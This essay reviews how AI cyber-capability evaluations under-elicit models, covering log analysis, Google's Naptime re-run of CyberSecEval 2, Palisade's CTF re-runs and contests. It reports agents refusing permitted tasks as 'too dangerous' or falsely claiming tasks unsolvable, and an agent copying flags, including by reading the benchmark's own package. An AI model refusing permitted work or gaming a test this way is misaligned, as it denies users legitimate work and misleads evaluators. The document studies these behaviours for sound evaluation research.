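Logs let outsiders check an evaluator's record of settings, which they would otherwise have to trust. The Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with the model version, the provider and the version of the evaluation code. Evaluators also label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

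With all of these logs, an outsider could count the configurations the evaluator tried and see whether the final one had done best during tuning. If the logs are dated, the outsider could also check whether the evaluator ran the final tasks too early. This would fill the gap in METR's proposed review, which covers only transcripts from the test set.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) explains how to search logs at scale. The UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the NIST body behind AI 800-2), METR and others wrote the paper jointly. An analyst first defines the purpose, builds a database of logs, explores them and narrows the question. The analyst then develops an automated scanner, validates it against human labels and uses the results.

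Their worked example begins with a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. The model attempted each task ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It matched 99% of the labels that a researcher had assigned by hand in a validation set. While checking these results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the environment broken, so they added this behaviour to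 the definition of an indirect refusal.

Once a scanner has flagged refusals, the evaluator can try further elicitation on those tasks, and an outsider with the same logs can check whether the evaluator did. Dubois and colleagues warn that some scanners start solving the task instead of grading it, and some report things that are not in the transcript, so it helps to make them cite the relevant passage.

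Logs can also reveal errors in the test itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 models on the airline version of τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

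Kirgis and colleagues call this under-elicitation, although the cause was bad tasks and not too little work on the models. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty half, so removing it was bound to nearly double the result. This correction is fair if those tasks were faulty. But the researchers focused their search partly on tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. They did check each question by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

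The main obstacle to outside checks is lack of access. Developers may object that publishing logs would reveal trade secrets or private data, or let future models train on the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Old logs can remain useful. According to NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation built a tool to search its historical transcripts for cheating.

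Even with access to the logs, a reviewer has to trust that they are complete, since an evaluator could delete a run in which the model did well. Complete logs would still record only the methods the evaluator tried. To judge whether an untried scaffold or prompt would have helped, the reviewer has to know about it already or run the model again.

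## Google's re-run of Meta's CyberSecEval 2

Google's security research team, Project Zero, published an early independent re-run of a test from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 in June 2024. Meta had reported scores near zero on the test. Project Zero gave one of the same models better tools and more attempts, and got a perfect score on part of it. The models are now long out of date, but Google also published its intermediate results, which show how much each change contributed. Palisade Research later re-ran another set of hacking tasks, InterCode-CTF.

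### Meta's test and its conclusion

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of security tests for language models. One part measured whether a model could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. Meta generated most of these programs at random, so that a model could not have memorised the answers, and paired each with a hidden solution to guarantee that it was solvable.

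Google re-ran two kinds of these tests. In the buffer overflow tests, the program doesn't check the length of its input, so an input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. The model scores 0.5 for changing a value stored there and 1 for changing it to the required value. The memory corruption tests cover a wider range of flaws, and the model scores 1 if it triggers the flaw and 0 otherwise.

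The model received the whole program in one prompt and had to reply with a single input, in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. It could not run the program or correct a mistake. According to Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation* documentation, the software then ran the compiled program on the model's answer and computed the score. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times and averaged the results, which gives a steadier estimate, but one that still measures performance on a single attempt. They tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support the answer format.

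GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on buffer overflow, where most models scored zero, and 0.16 on memory corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They expected models to get better at exploitation as their coding improved. Hugging Face's summary of the results, *CyberSecEval 2*, repeated the conclusion about attacks without mentioning that the models had no tools and no space to reason.

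The scores fairly reflected what the models did under these conditions. A reader who uses them to forecast real attacks has to assume that attackers would use a model in much the same way, asking for one answer and never testing it.

### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, liked Meta's randomly generated programs and its clear-cut scoring, but thought the set-up made the tasks unrealistically difficult. A human expert forms a hypothesis, tests it and tries again. They proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work:

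- room to reason at length before answering;
- an interactive environment, in which the model can correct a near miss;
- specialised tools, such as those a human researcher would use;
- automatic verification that leaves no doubt about whether a solution works;
- several independent attempts, because models were inefficient at exploring different hypotheses within one attempt.

Their scaffold, Project Naptime, put these into practice. The model could look up parts of the program, write short scripts to do calculations or build inputs, and run the program in a debugger to see what was happening inside it. When the model reported success, a separate component checked the claim. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps. The team had been developing Naptime since mid-2023, mainly to find variants of known flaws, so it did not design the scaffold around Meta's test.

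The re-run covered two of the models Meta had tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and two newer Google models. Glazunov and Brand also tried Mistral models, but could not get the scaffold to work reliably with them. They left out Meta's other exploitation tests, on databases and satisfying a program's input checks, so the re-run addresses only part of the evidence for Meta's conclusion.

### Attempts and scaffold on the buffer overflow tests

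Glazunov and Brand first repeated the test with Meta's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, compared with 0.05 in Meta's paper. They don't explain the difference, but both scores are close to zero. If the model had scored 0.40 on Meta's prompt, most of any later gain would have come from something other than Naptime.

Google's researchers then gave each model more attempts with the same prompt, and finally ran it in Naptime. A model's score over several attempts is the average of its best scores on each task.

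| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With Meta's prompt, twenty attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20. This overstates what the extra attempts achieved, because the model fully solved none of the tasks and got partial credit of 0.5 on about 40% of them. To get that credit, it only had to produce an input whose length fell in a narrow range. The GPT models' answers varied more than the Gemini models' did, so they met this condition more often. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts they allowed.

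The Naptime scaffold raised the score to 0.71 on a single attempt and to 1.00 within ten. The scaffold accounts for most of the total gain from 0.02 to 1.00, but its exact share depends on whether it or the extra attempts are counted first, because each makes the other more useful. If the attempts are counted first, they add 0.18 and the scaffold adds 0.80. If the scaffold is counted first, it adds 0.69 and the attempts add 0.29.

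Google's headline claim was an improvement of "up to 20x", the ratio of 1.00 to Meta's 0.05. The ratio compares at least ten attempts with the scaffold to one attempt without it. On one attempt each, the ratio is about 14 with Meta's published score as the baseline and about 35 with Google's reproduction as the baseline. The two baselines differ by only 0.03, so the ratios are not very informative and the scores are a better guide.

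The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from Naptime, since it has to request code, write working scripts, run the program and report the result, all in one attempt. Meta's prompt also never mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, and Glazunov and Brand had kept this omission in Naptime. When they added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than the scaffold had produced without the sentence. They did not report trying the sentence with Meta's original set-up, so it is unclear how much of Meta's low scores came from models not knowing what to do.

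### A new crash detector and an unintended solution

On the memory corruption tests, the model has to make the program crash. But a program can corrupt its own memory and keep running, so a good answer may get no credit. Glazunov and Brand therefore added AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid uses of memory as they happen. They reported scores for Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer separately from those for Naptime, which also uses AddressSanitizer.

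While reviewing the results, Google found that several of the test programs had a much easier solution than Meta intended. These programs contained a check that crashed them when the input included an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the real flaw. Google removed the check and reran the tests. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after.

| Set-up | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
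|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt and crash check, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| New detector added, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| New detector, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The new detector alone doubled the score on the original tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32. It changed the scoring but not the elicitation, since the model got the same prompt and the same single attempt. The new score is arguably more accurate, but anyone who compared Naptime's result directly with Meta's would have credited the scaffold with successes that Meta's prompt could also produce.

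On the corrected tasks, the score rises by 0.43, from 0.12 to 0.55. The detector accounts for 0.14, or about a third of the rise. Allowing twenty attempts with Meta's prompt adds 0.06, and then switching to Naptime adds 0.23. If Naptime is introduced before the extra attempts, however, it adds only 0.06 and the attempts add 0.23, so an evaluator who ran only one attempt per task would have seen little benefit from Naptime.

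With one attempt, some models did slightly worse in Naptime than with Meta's prompt and the new detector. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.27 to 0.22 on the corrected tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.22 to 0.19. Glazunov and Brand give no error bars, so these drops may be noise. They could also be real, because a scaffold with many parts gives a model more ways to fail. With twenty attempts, both models did better in Naptime.

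GPT-4 Turbo solved 51% of the corrected tasks within ten attempts. If it had a 32% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt, it would have solved about 98%. Some tasks must have been much harder for it than others, and a few more attempts might not have helped much with the hardest.

The unintended solution had inflated almost every GPT-4 Turbo score, including the one with Meta's own set-up, and had inflated the highest score most. A search for faults that focuses on failed tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues' search partly did, would probably miss a task that is too easy, so evaluators who want an accurate score also need to read the successful attempts.

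Glazunov and Brand published the correction and both full tables in the same post, but its introduction still gives 0.76 as the new top score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* repeated the 0.76 score without mentioning 0.55.

### The baseline of 0.24

Google's introduction also gives the earlier memory corruption score as 0.24, whereas its table gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.16. In the data behind Meta's *CyberSecEval* leaderboard, available on Hugging Face, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1595 and Mistral Small scored highest, at 0.2356. Google's introduction had compared the best result from any model in Meta's test with the best result from any model in its own.

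Comparing a result with the best reported score is a legitimate way to report a new record. Cloud Wars reports that one of Google's charts, for buffer overflow, called its baseline the "best reported score". But the comparison does not measure how much a particular model improved with better elicitation, and readers could easily think it does. Infosecurity Magazine described the tests as runs of GPT-4 Turbo and said the score improved from 0.24 to 0.76.

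In this case, the mismatch between models made the gain look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 on the original tasks, or from 0.12 to 0.55 on the corrected ones. It is unknown how Naptime would have affected Mistral Small's score, because Google could not run the Mistral models reliably. The buffer overflow comparison has no such mismatch, since GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in both tests.

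### What the re-run did not separate

Glazunov and Brand made some changes one at a time (adding attempts, changing the detector and correcting the tasks), but they introduced all the parts of Naptime together. Their tables therefore don't show whether the debugger mattered more than the room to reason. A run of Meta's prompt, changed only to let the model think before answering, would have been useful. If that had produced most of the gain, Meta could have avoided most of the under-elicitation with almost no extra effort.

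An attempt in Naptime can also take 16 steps, while an attempt with Meta's prompt is a single reply. Twenty single replies therefore require roughly as many model responses as one long Naptime attempt. On buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with twenty replies and 0.71 with one Naptime attempt, so the scaffold did more there than give the model extra chances. On the corrected memory tasks, it scored 0.32 both ways. Token counts would allow a better comparison, but Glazunov and Brand don't report them.

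Google's scores, like Meta's, are lower bounds on what these models could do, and another team might well have got higher ones. Google had not searched extensively for the best settings, and further experiments with the Gemini models raised the scores again. On the uncorrected memory tasks, going from twenty attempts to forty raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.53 to 0.67 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.60 to 0.68. With twenty attempts of up to 32 steps each, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.76.

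Glazunov and Brand describe no separate development set. This matters little for the main tables, since Naptime predates Meta's test and they left Meta's omission in the prompt uncorrected. It matters more for Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 0.72, because they wrote the extra sentence used for that score after reading runs on the test tasks. They presented that result as an experiment and kept it out of the main results.

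### What the scores meant for security work

Despite GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score, Google's Glazunov and Brand described what the models could do as "admittedly rather basic" research, and thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's tasks always contain a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input, whereas much of the skill in real research lies in deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the tasks to targeted fuzzing, in which a researcher feeds many generated inputs to one part of a program to see whether it crashes.

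Google and Meta mostly agreed about the practical importance of the models of early 2024. Google's result undermined Meta's evidence more than Meta's conclusion. Low scores had seemed to show that models could not exploit even toy programs. Once that proved false, any reassurance had to rest on the difference between toy programs and real ones, which was a weaker basis for a safety policy because nobody had measured that difference.

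Some evidence about real programs came within months, when Big Sleep, a project that developed from Naptime, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Willison, 2024, *1st November 2024*). In the re-run, the same model had scored 0.01 on buffer overflow with Meta's prompt. The Big Sleep team called its results "highly experimental" and said that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective (quoted in Hasnain, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

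### Meta's later versions

Meta responded about a month after Google's post, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the exploitation test had relied on a single prompt and that tools and scaffolds could improve the results. They cited Naptime's twentyfold gain and listed "maximizing model efficacy" among the directions for future work. But they still used the single prompt to test Meta's new Llama 3 405B model, which scored 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a result they judged not to be a breakthrough.

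The comparison between models remains unreliable even with this limitation acknowledged. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.19 and 0.20 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt and twenty attempts, but 0.21 and 1.00 in Naptime. A weak set-up can therefore hide large differences between models as well as lower all their scores, so Llama's results on a single prompt are little evidence of how it would compare with its rivals in a good scaffold.

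Wan and colleagues drew a similar inference from a new test in which Llama 3 models issued commands to attack a practice computer. Every attempt to exploit the machine failed across 85 runs, and the researchers rated the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low. They had not tried standard techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, and they acknowledged that attackers who put more time into prompts, fine-tuning or a scaffold might do better. Meta was releasing these models publicly, so attackers could do all three.

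Meta's next version, CyberSecEval 4, did include a test designed for agents, but it measures defence. Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) describes a benchmark that compares how well AI tools repair 136 real bugs. Meta kept the older exploitation tests in the suite.

### How far newer models have moved on

The original tests are still available in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made evaluations. Its version, *CyberSecEval_2*, was updated in February 2026 and runs each exploitation task four times by default. It lists no scores for current models, so progress since 2024 is easier to see on a harder benchmark.

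CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 1,507 confirmed flaws from 188 large open-source projects. The security company TrendAI (2026) published a scoreboard in August 2026 on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 84.5% of the flaws and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime could crash only about half of the corrected memory programs, which were each about 100 lines long. In *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), depthfirst, which also sells security tools, considers the standard level of CyberGym close to saturation and notes that this level gives the model a description of the flaw, so it does not test whether the model can discover one.

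Part of the improvement since 2024 may again come from the set-up. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, reproduced 11.6% of the flaws in a May 2026 run. Both the model and the scaffold differ between that result and the 84.5%. TrendAI's system scored more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company credits the software around the model for the higher score. About 30% of that system's solutions used no language model, so its score doesn't measure any model's ability.

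Google could separate the scaffold's effect from the model's because it ran the same model with and without the scaffold. This is harder with long agent tasks, where a single reply may not be a meaningful baseline. The UK's AISI wrote that it could not precisely quantify how much the scaffold and the model each contributed in its later cyber tests.

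## Palisade Research's re-run and open contests

Six months after Google published Project Naptime, Palisade Research, a group that tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, re-ran a different benchmark and also raised the scores sharply. The benchmark, InterCode-CTF, is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. Palisade then offered prizes to outsiders to see whether competing teams would draw out more capability than a single team.

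### The InterCode-CTF re-run

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes Palisade's re-run as a rise from 40% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation, but only the 92% came from GPT-4o. The 40% came from an older model, GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 tasks when the benchmark's creators tested it. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) provides a better baseline because it also reports results for GPT-4o in a set-up close to the original. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks there with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In Palisade's improved scaffold, it solved 79 with five attempts.

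Elicitation therefore raised the share of tasks the same model solved from about half to 92%. Extra attempts can't explain this gain, since the better agent had half as many. For its headline figure of 95%, or 81 tasks, Palisade used a second model, o1-preview, to plan and GPT-4o to do the rest.

The comparisons with earlier teams are looser. Palisade left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. EnIGMA, another team's more elaborate agent, had solved 72% of the full set. If the 15 omitted tasks count as failures, Palisade's score falls to 81% and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 percentage points to 9. Palisade also compared its result with Google DeepMind's 29%, but that score came from Gemini 1.0, which Palisade did not run.

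The changes to the scaffold were mostly simple. The original agent could issue ten commands per task and saw only its last five commands, with each result cut to 500 characters. Palisade gave it the full history, longer results and up to 30 turns, and installed programs the model had tried to use. The model also had to reply in a fixed format, write down its reasoning before each command (a technique called ReAct) and make a plan partway through. A more complex method, in which the agent explored several approaches and kept the most promising, did no better.

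Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the best agent at a time, which researchers call an ablation study:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
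| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Differences of two to four tasks may be chance, because the agents' results varied between attempts and the table has no error bars. The loss of eight tasks from the command format is less likely to be chance. METR would probably call such failures spurious, since the scaffold couldn't read the model's commands.

When the researchers undid the scaffold changes one at a time, the losses added up to 21 tasks, yet the best agent solved 38 more tasks than GPT-4o had solved with ten attempts in the original set-up. When one change was removed, the others may have compensated for it. Some of the gain may also have come from changes that the researchers did not reverse, such as the written reasoning, which they considered their most important improvement.

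Palisade had no separate test set. Its researchers read logs from the benchmark tasks, changed the agent in response and tried new designs on the tasks still unsolved. The 95% score may therefore overstate how well the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind.

### Did the model remember the answers?

Public solutions in the training data could also have raised the score. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this when an agent based on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got stuck and submitted flags (the secret answers) from other tasks. To test for memorization, they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the tasks were easy.

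Even if all nine answers came from memory, they explain little of the result, because GPT-4o would still have solved at least 70 of the other 76 tasks, or 92%. But the test detects only memorised flags. A model might instead remember the method from a published solution and carry it out, which would look like ordinary problem-solving.

Memory of that kind would also help in the original set-up, so it explains the gain only if the better scaffold let the model use more of what it remembered. That is possible because a model that recalls a method still needs working tools to apply it. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that the improvement was genuine. Their evidence is stronger for a real gain from elicitation than for the 95% score as a measure of hacking ability.

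### Two contests in March 2025

A live contest avoids both problems, because entrants can prepare on old challenges but can't tune their agents on the new ones or remember solutions to them. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), an account of the company's own contest entries, lists novelty as one of the advantages.

Palisade held its first contest, AI vs. Humans, on March 14th–16th with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and competed for a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge.

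A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual competition, which had 62 varied challenges. Only two AI teams took part, with four agents between them.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved, of 20 | Rank, of 403 | Cyber Apocalypse: solved, of 62 | Rank, of 8,129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
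| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade, ReAct&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

Four of the seven agents that Petrov and Volkov list for AI vs. Humans solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. By either count, the challenges were too easy to measure the best agents' full ability. Palisade had aimed for a difficulty at which its own ReAct&Plan agent from the InterCode re-run would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 70%, and the best AI entrants solved 95%.

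Because so many agents solved 19 challenges, their rank depended on speed. Hack The Box reports that 19 human teams solved every challenge, so an agent that missed one could place no higher than 20th. FCT appears to be Anthropic's entry, since Anthropic reports the same score and rank for Claude. The researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment and started the agent 32 minutes late. According to Anthropic, Claude would otherwise have finished first among the AI teams.

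Every agent failed the same challenge, which about 14% of the human teams solved. Hack The Box suggested that the challenge might have required inspecting a program while it ran, or untangling heavily disguised code, but confirmed neither. Several teams failing with different scaffolds is better evidence of a limit than one team failing, but it doesn't show whether the models lacked the ability or the agents lacked a suitable tool.

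### Five hundred hours and seventeen

Alias Robotics had spent about 500 hours on the scaffold for its agent, CAI. The entrant who built Imperturbable reported spending 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts. He stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that it could use easily. Both agents solved 19 challenges. Palisade's agent, an off-the-shelf copy of Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, also solved 19.

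The other 483 hours may still have been useful. CAI's developers were building a general security product, and the contest had no harder challenges on which the extra work could show. The 17-hour figure also excludes the work others put into EnIGMA and Claude Code, which the entrant started from. If a report of elicitation effort counts only the evaluator's own hours, a team that builds its own tools will look more thorough than one that borrows better ones.

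Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough to separate the agents, but some of the difficulty came from Palisade's scaffolds. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffolds to do. Its Claude Code agent fell from 19 of 20 challenges to 5 of 62. Anyone who saw only the second score could have concluded that the model was poor at hacking, when it could not attempt most of the challenges. Petrov and Volkov disclose this limitation in a footnote.

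CAI's 20 of 62 also doesn't show how many more challenges it would have solved with more time. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a later paper on the team's contest results, reports that the team stopped the agent after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. The competition ran for days, and CAI fell to 859th as other teams overtook it.

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a time horizon, concluding that agents could solve, about half the time, challenges that took the median participant around an hour. This estimate is best read as a lower bound because it is based on one agent that its owners switched off early and three that could not attempt most of the tasks.

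### Paying outsiders to raise the score

Based on these contests, Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", which would pay outsiders for getting the best performance they can from AI on a given task. Organisers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests a year, so a government could fund prizes and AI tracks at existing events. Developers could use the results to check their own evaluations. Bounties are appealing because different teams make different mistakes. If one team forgets to let its agent reach external machines, another probably won't.

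The contests support part of this. For $7,500 in prizes, Palisade learned within a weekend that agents could do far more than it had expected. But the prizes did not pay for the work behind the results. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that they won $750, or $1.50 an hour for 500 hours of work. Their company had other reasons to build the agent and could advertise the result. A bounty on a task with no commercial use might attract much less work.

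The contest's clearest weakness was that it failed to recruit many of the people best placed to find a higher score. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on offensive AI, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most did not reply. Palisade suspected that they already had customers or could prove themselves in other ways. One start-up, Alias Robotics, came forward without an invitation. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited AI laboratories took part, and the remaining entrants were individuals.

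A prize for the highest rank also does not exactly reward good elicitation. Once a team is ahead, it gains nothing by solving more challenges, and if speed breaks ties, it may prefer a fast agent to a thorough one. Paying for each challenge that no earlier entrant had solved would give teams a better reason to continue, but some challenges would have to be hard enough to remain unsolved.

Entrants also choose their own models. This makes sense if a government wants to know what attackers can do with AI in general. A developer that needs a result for one model would have to make every team use that model. Otherwise, the scoreboard would mix differences between models with differences in elicitation. Even then, a high score would be only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a low score would not show whether anyone had tried hard, because the scoreboard doesn't record hours, failed methods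 or computing costs.

The Cyber Security Awareness Week competition, a student contest, deals with part of that last problem by requiring teams to submit conversation logs or the complete record of what their agent did. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, explain that a correct flag earns nothing if the record doesn't show how the team reached it. The records let a reviewer see whether a success came from the model or from a person steering it. But the 2025 rules gave creativity more weight than challenges solved, so the contest was not a search for the highest score. An elicitation bounty could borrow the rule about records and also require entrants to report their hours, costs and abandoned methods.

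### Contests since March 2025

Claude's other results that spring depended heavily on the contest. It solved 32 of 41 challenges in a competition for high-school students, but none at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest events. Anthropic says about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. When a contest is too hard, every agent scores zero, so the results show as little about the effect of better elicitation as those from a contest that is too easy. In the high-school contest, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed challenges into a chat window, and much faster once it had access to standard hacking tools.

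By the autumn, a newer model, GPT-5, was competitive at hard events with very little elicitation. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) pasted challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS, one of the year's top contests, and beat roughly 90% of teams at two others. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution and corrected it after the researchers showed it the error message. The result is therefore partly a joint effort, but a simple scaffold could provide the same kind of help.

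Recruitment was much better at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges that Hack The Box held in November 2025. 156 AI teams and 1,337 human-only teams registered. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), one of the entrants, reports that the top three AI teams would share $50,000 in AI credits. His agent came fifth with 38 of 45 flags. He solved nothing by hand, but when the agents gave up he encouraged them to try new approaches. He also published the records of every attempt, so others can see where he stepped in.

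CAI won with 41 flags. It had lost ground in earlier contests by stopping early, so its developers rebuilt it to run for longer, and this time it worked for 43 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sell the product and praise its results highly, but their change of approach is useful evidence that the March score reflected a choice about running time. They also criticise AI developers for publishing cyber scores without the scaffold, token use or costs, details that most contest scoreboards also omit.

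The NeuroGrid results also suggest that who does the elicitation matters. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports that experienced groups gained from agents while less skilled ones did worse. Teams chose which side to enter, so the effects of skill and AI use are hard to separate. Still, an evaluator who recruits many weak teams may learn less than one who recruits a few strong ones. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) took the second approach and asked one of the top NeuroGrid teams to run its agent on the study's own set of challenges.

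### Benchmarks that use live competitions

Researchers can also enter several agents in ordinary contests and compare them on the same new tasks. Separate accounts would clutter the scoreboard, while a shared account would show one agent what another had solved. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoids both problems with software that sits between the agents and the contest. The software shows each agent only its own progress and sends the contest only the first correct answer to each challenge.

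Lee and colleagues tested three models in two existing scaffolds at five contests in 2025. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, a fixed set from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Memorised solutions could explain the difference, but so could harder live challenges, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. When they told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the old tasks, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They interpret this as a sign of memorisation, though the instruction might also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

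Web access created a more obvious problem because the agent could copy answers. An agent with a search tool solved 24% of the old challenges, compared with 13% without one. The logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied a flag from an outside source. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it. To prevent copying, evaluators can use new challenges instead of removing web access, which human contestants and attackers also have.

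The live scores are a poor estimate of the most these models could do. Lee and colleagues allowed three attempts at each challenge and about $3 per attempt, and running out of money was among the most common causes of failure. They couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error before the contests ended. A live contest gives evaluators clean tasks but little time to study and fix failures, which is the core of METR's method.

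### Access and secrecy

A developer most needs to know about missed capabilities before release, when outsiders normally can't use the model. Opening it to hundreds of contestants would give them the capability the developer is trying to assess and make leaks more likely. Contests on public models avoid these problems, and although their results come after the decision to release, they can still prompt a reassessment. The UK's AI Security Institute counts new agent frameworks from third parties among the developments that could reveal new abilities in a model after its first evaluation.

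Contestants usually face a model's safeguards as well. AISI can disable a developer's filters because it is a trusted testing partner, but the public can't, so some failures in a contest may only be refusals or blocked requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes public bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic that reward people for finding ways past such safeguards, which tests the safeguards rather than the model's underlying capability.

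Evaluators can get around some of these limits by buying the contestants' methods without giving them the model. In November 2024, AISI opened a bounty for new evaluations of autonomous AI and for scaffolds that it could purchase or license. Scaffolds had to run on Inspect, the institute's testing software, so the institute could run them on models that their developers never see. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for successful evaluation tasks. At that rate, CAI's 500 hours would have cost £50,000 to £100,000, which is probably closer to the real price of sustained outside effort than $7,500 is.

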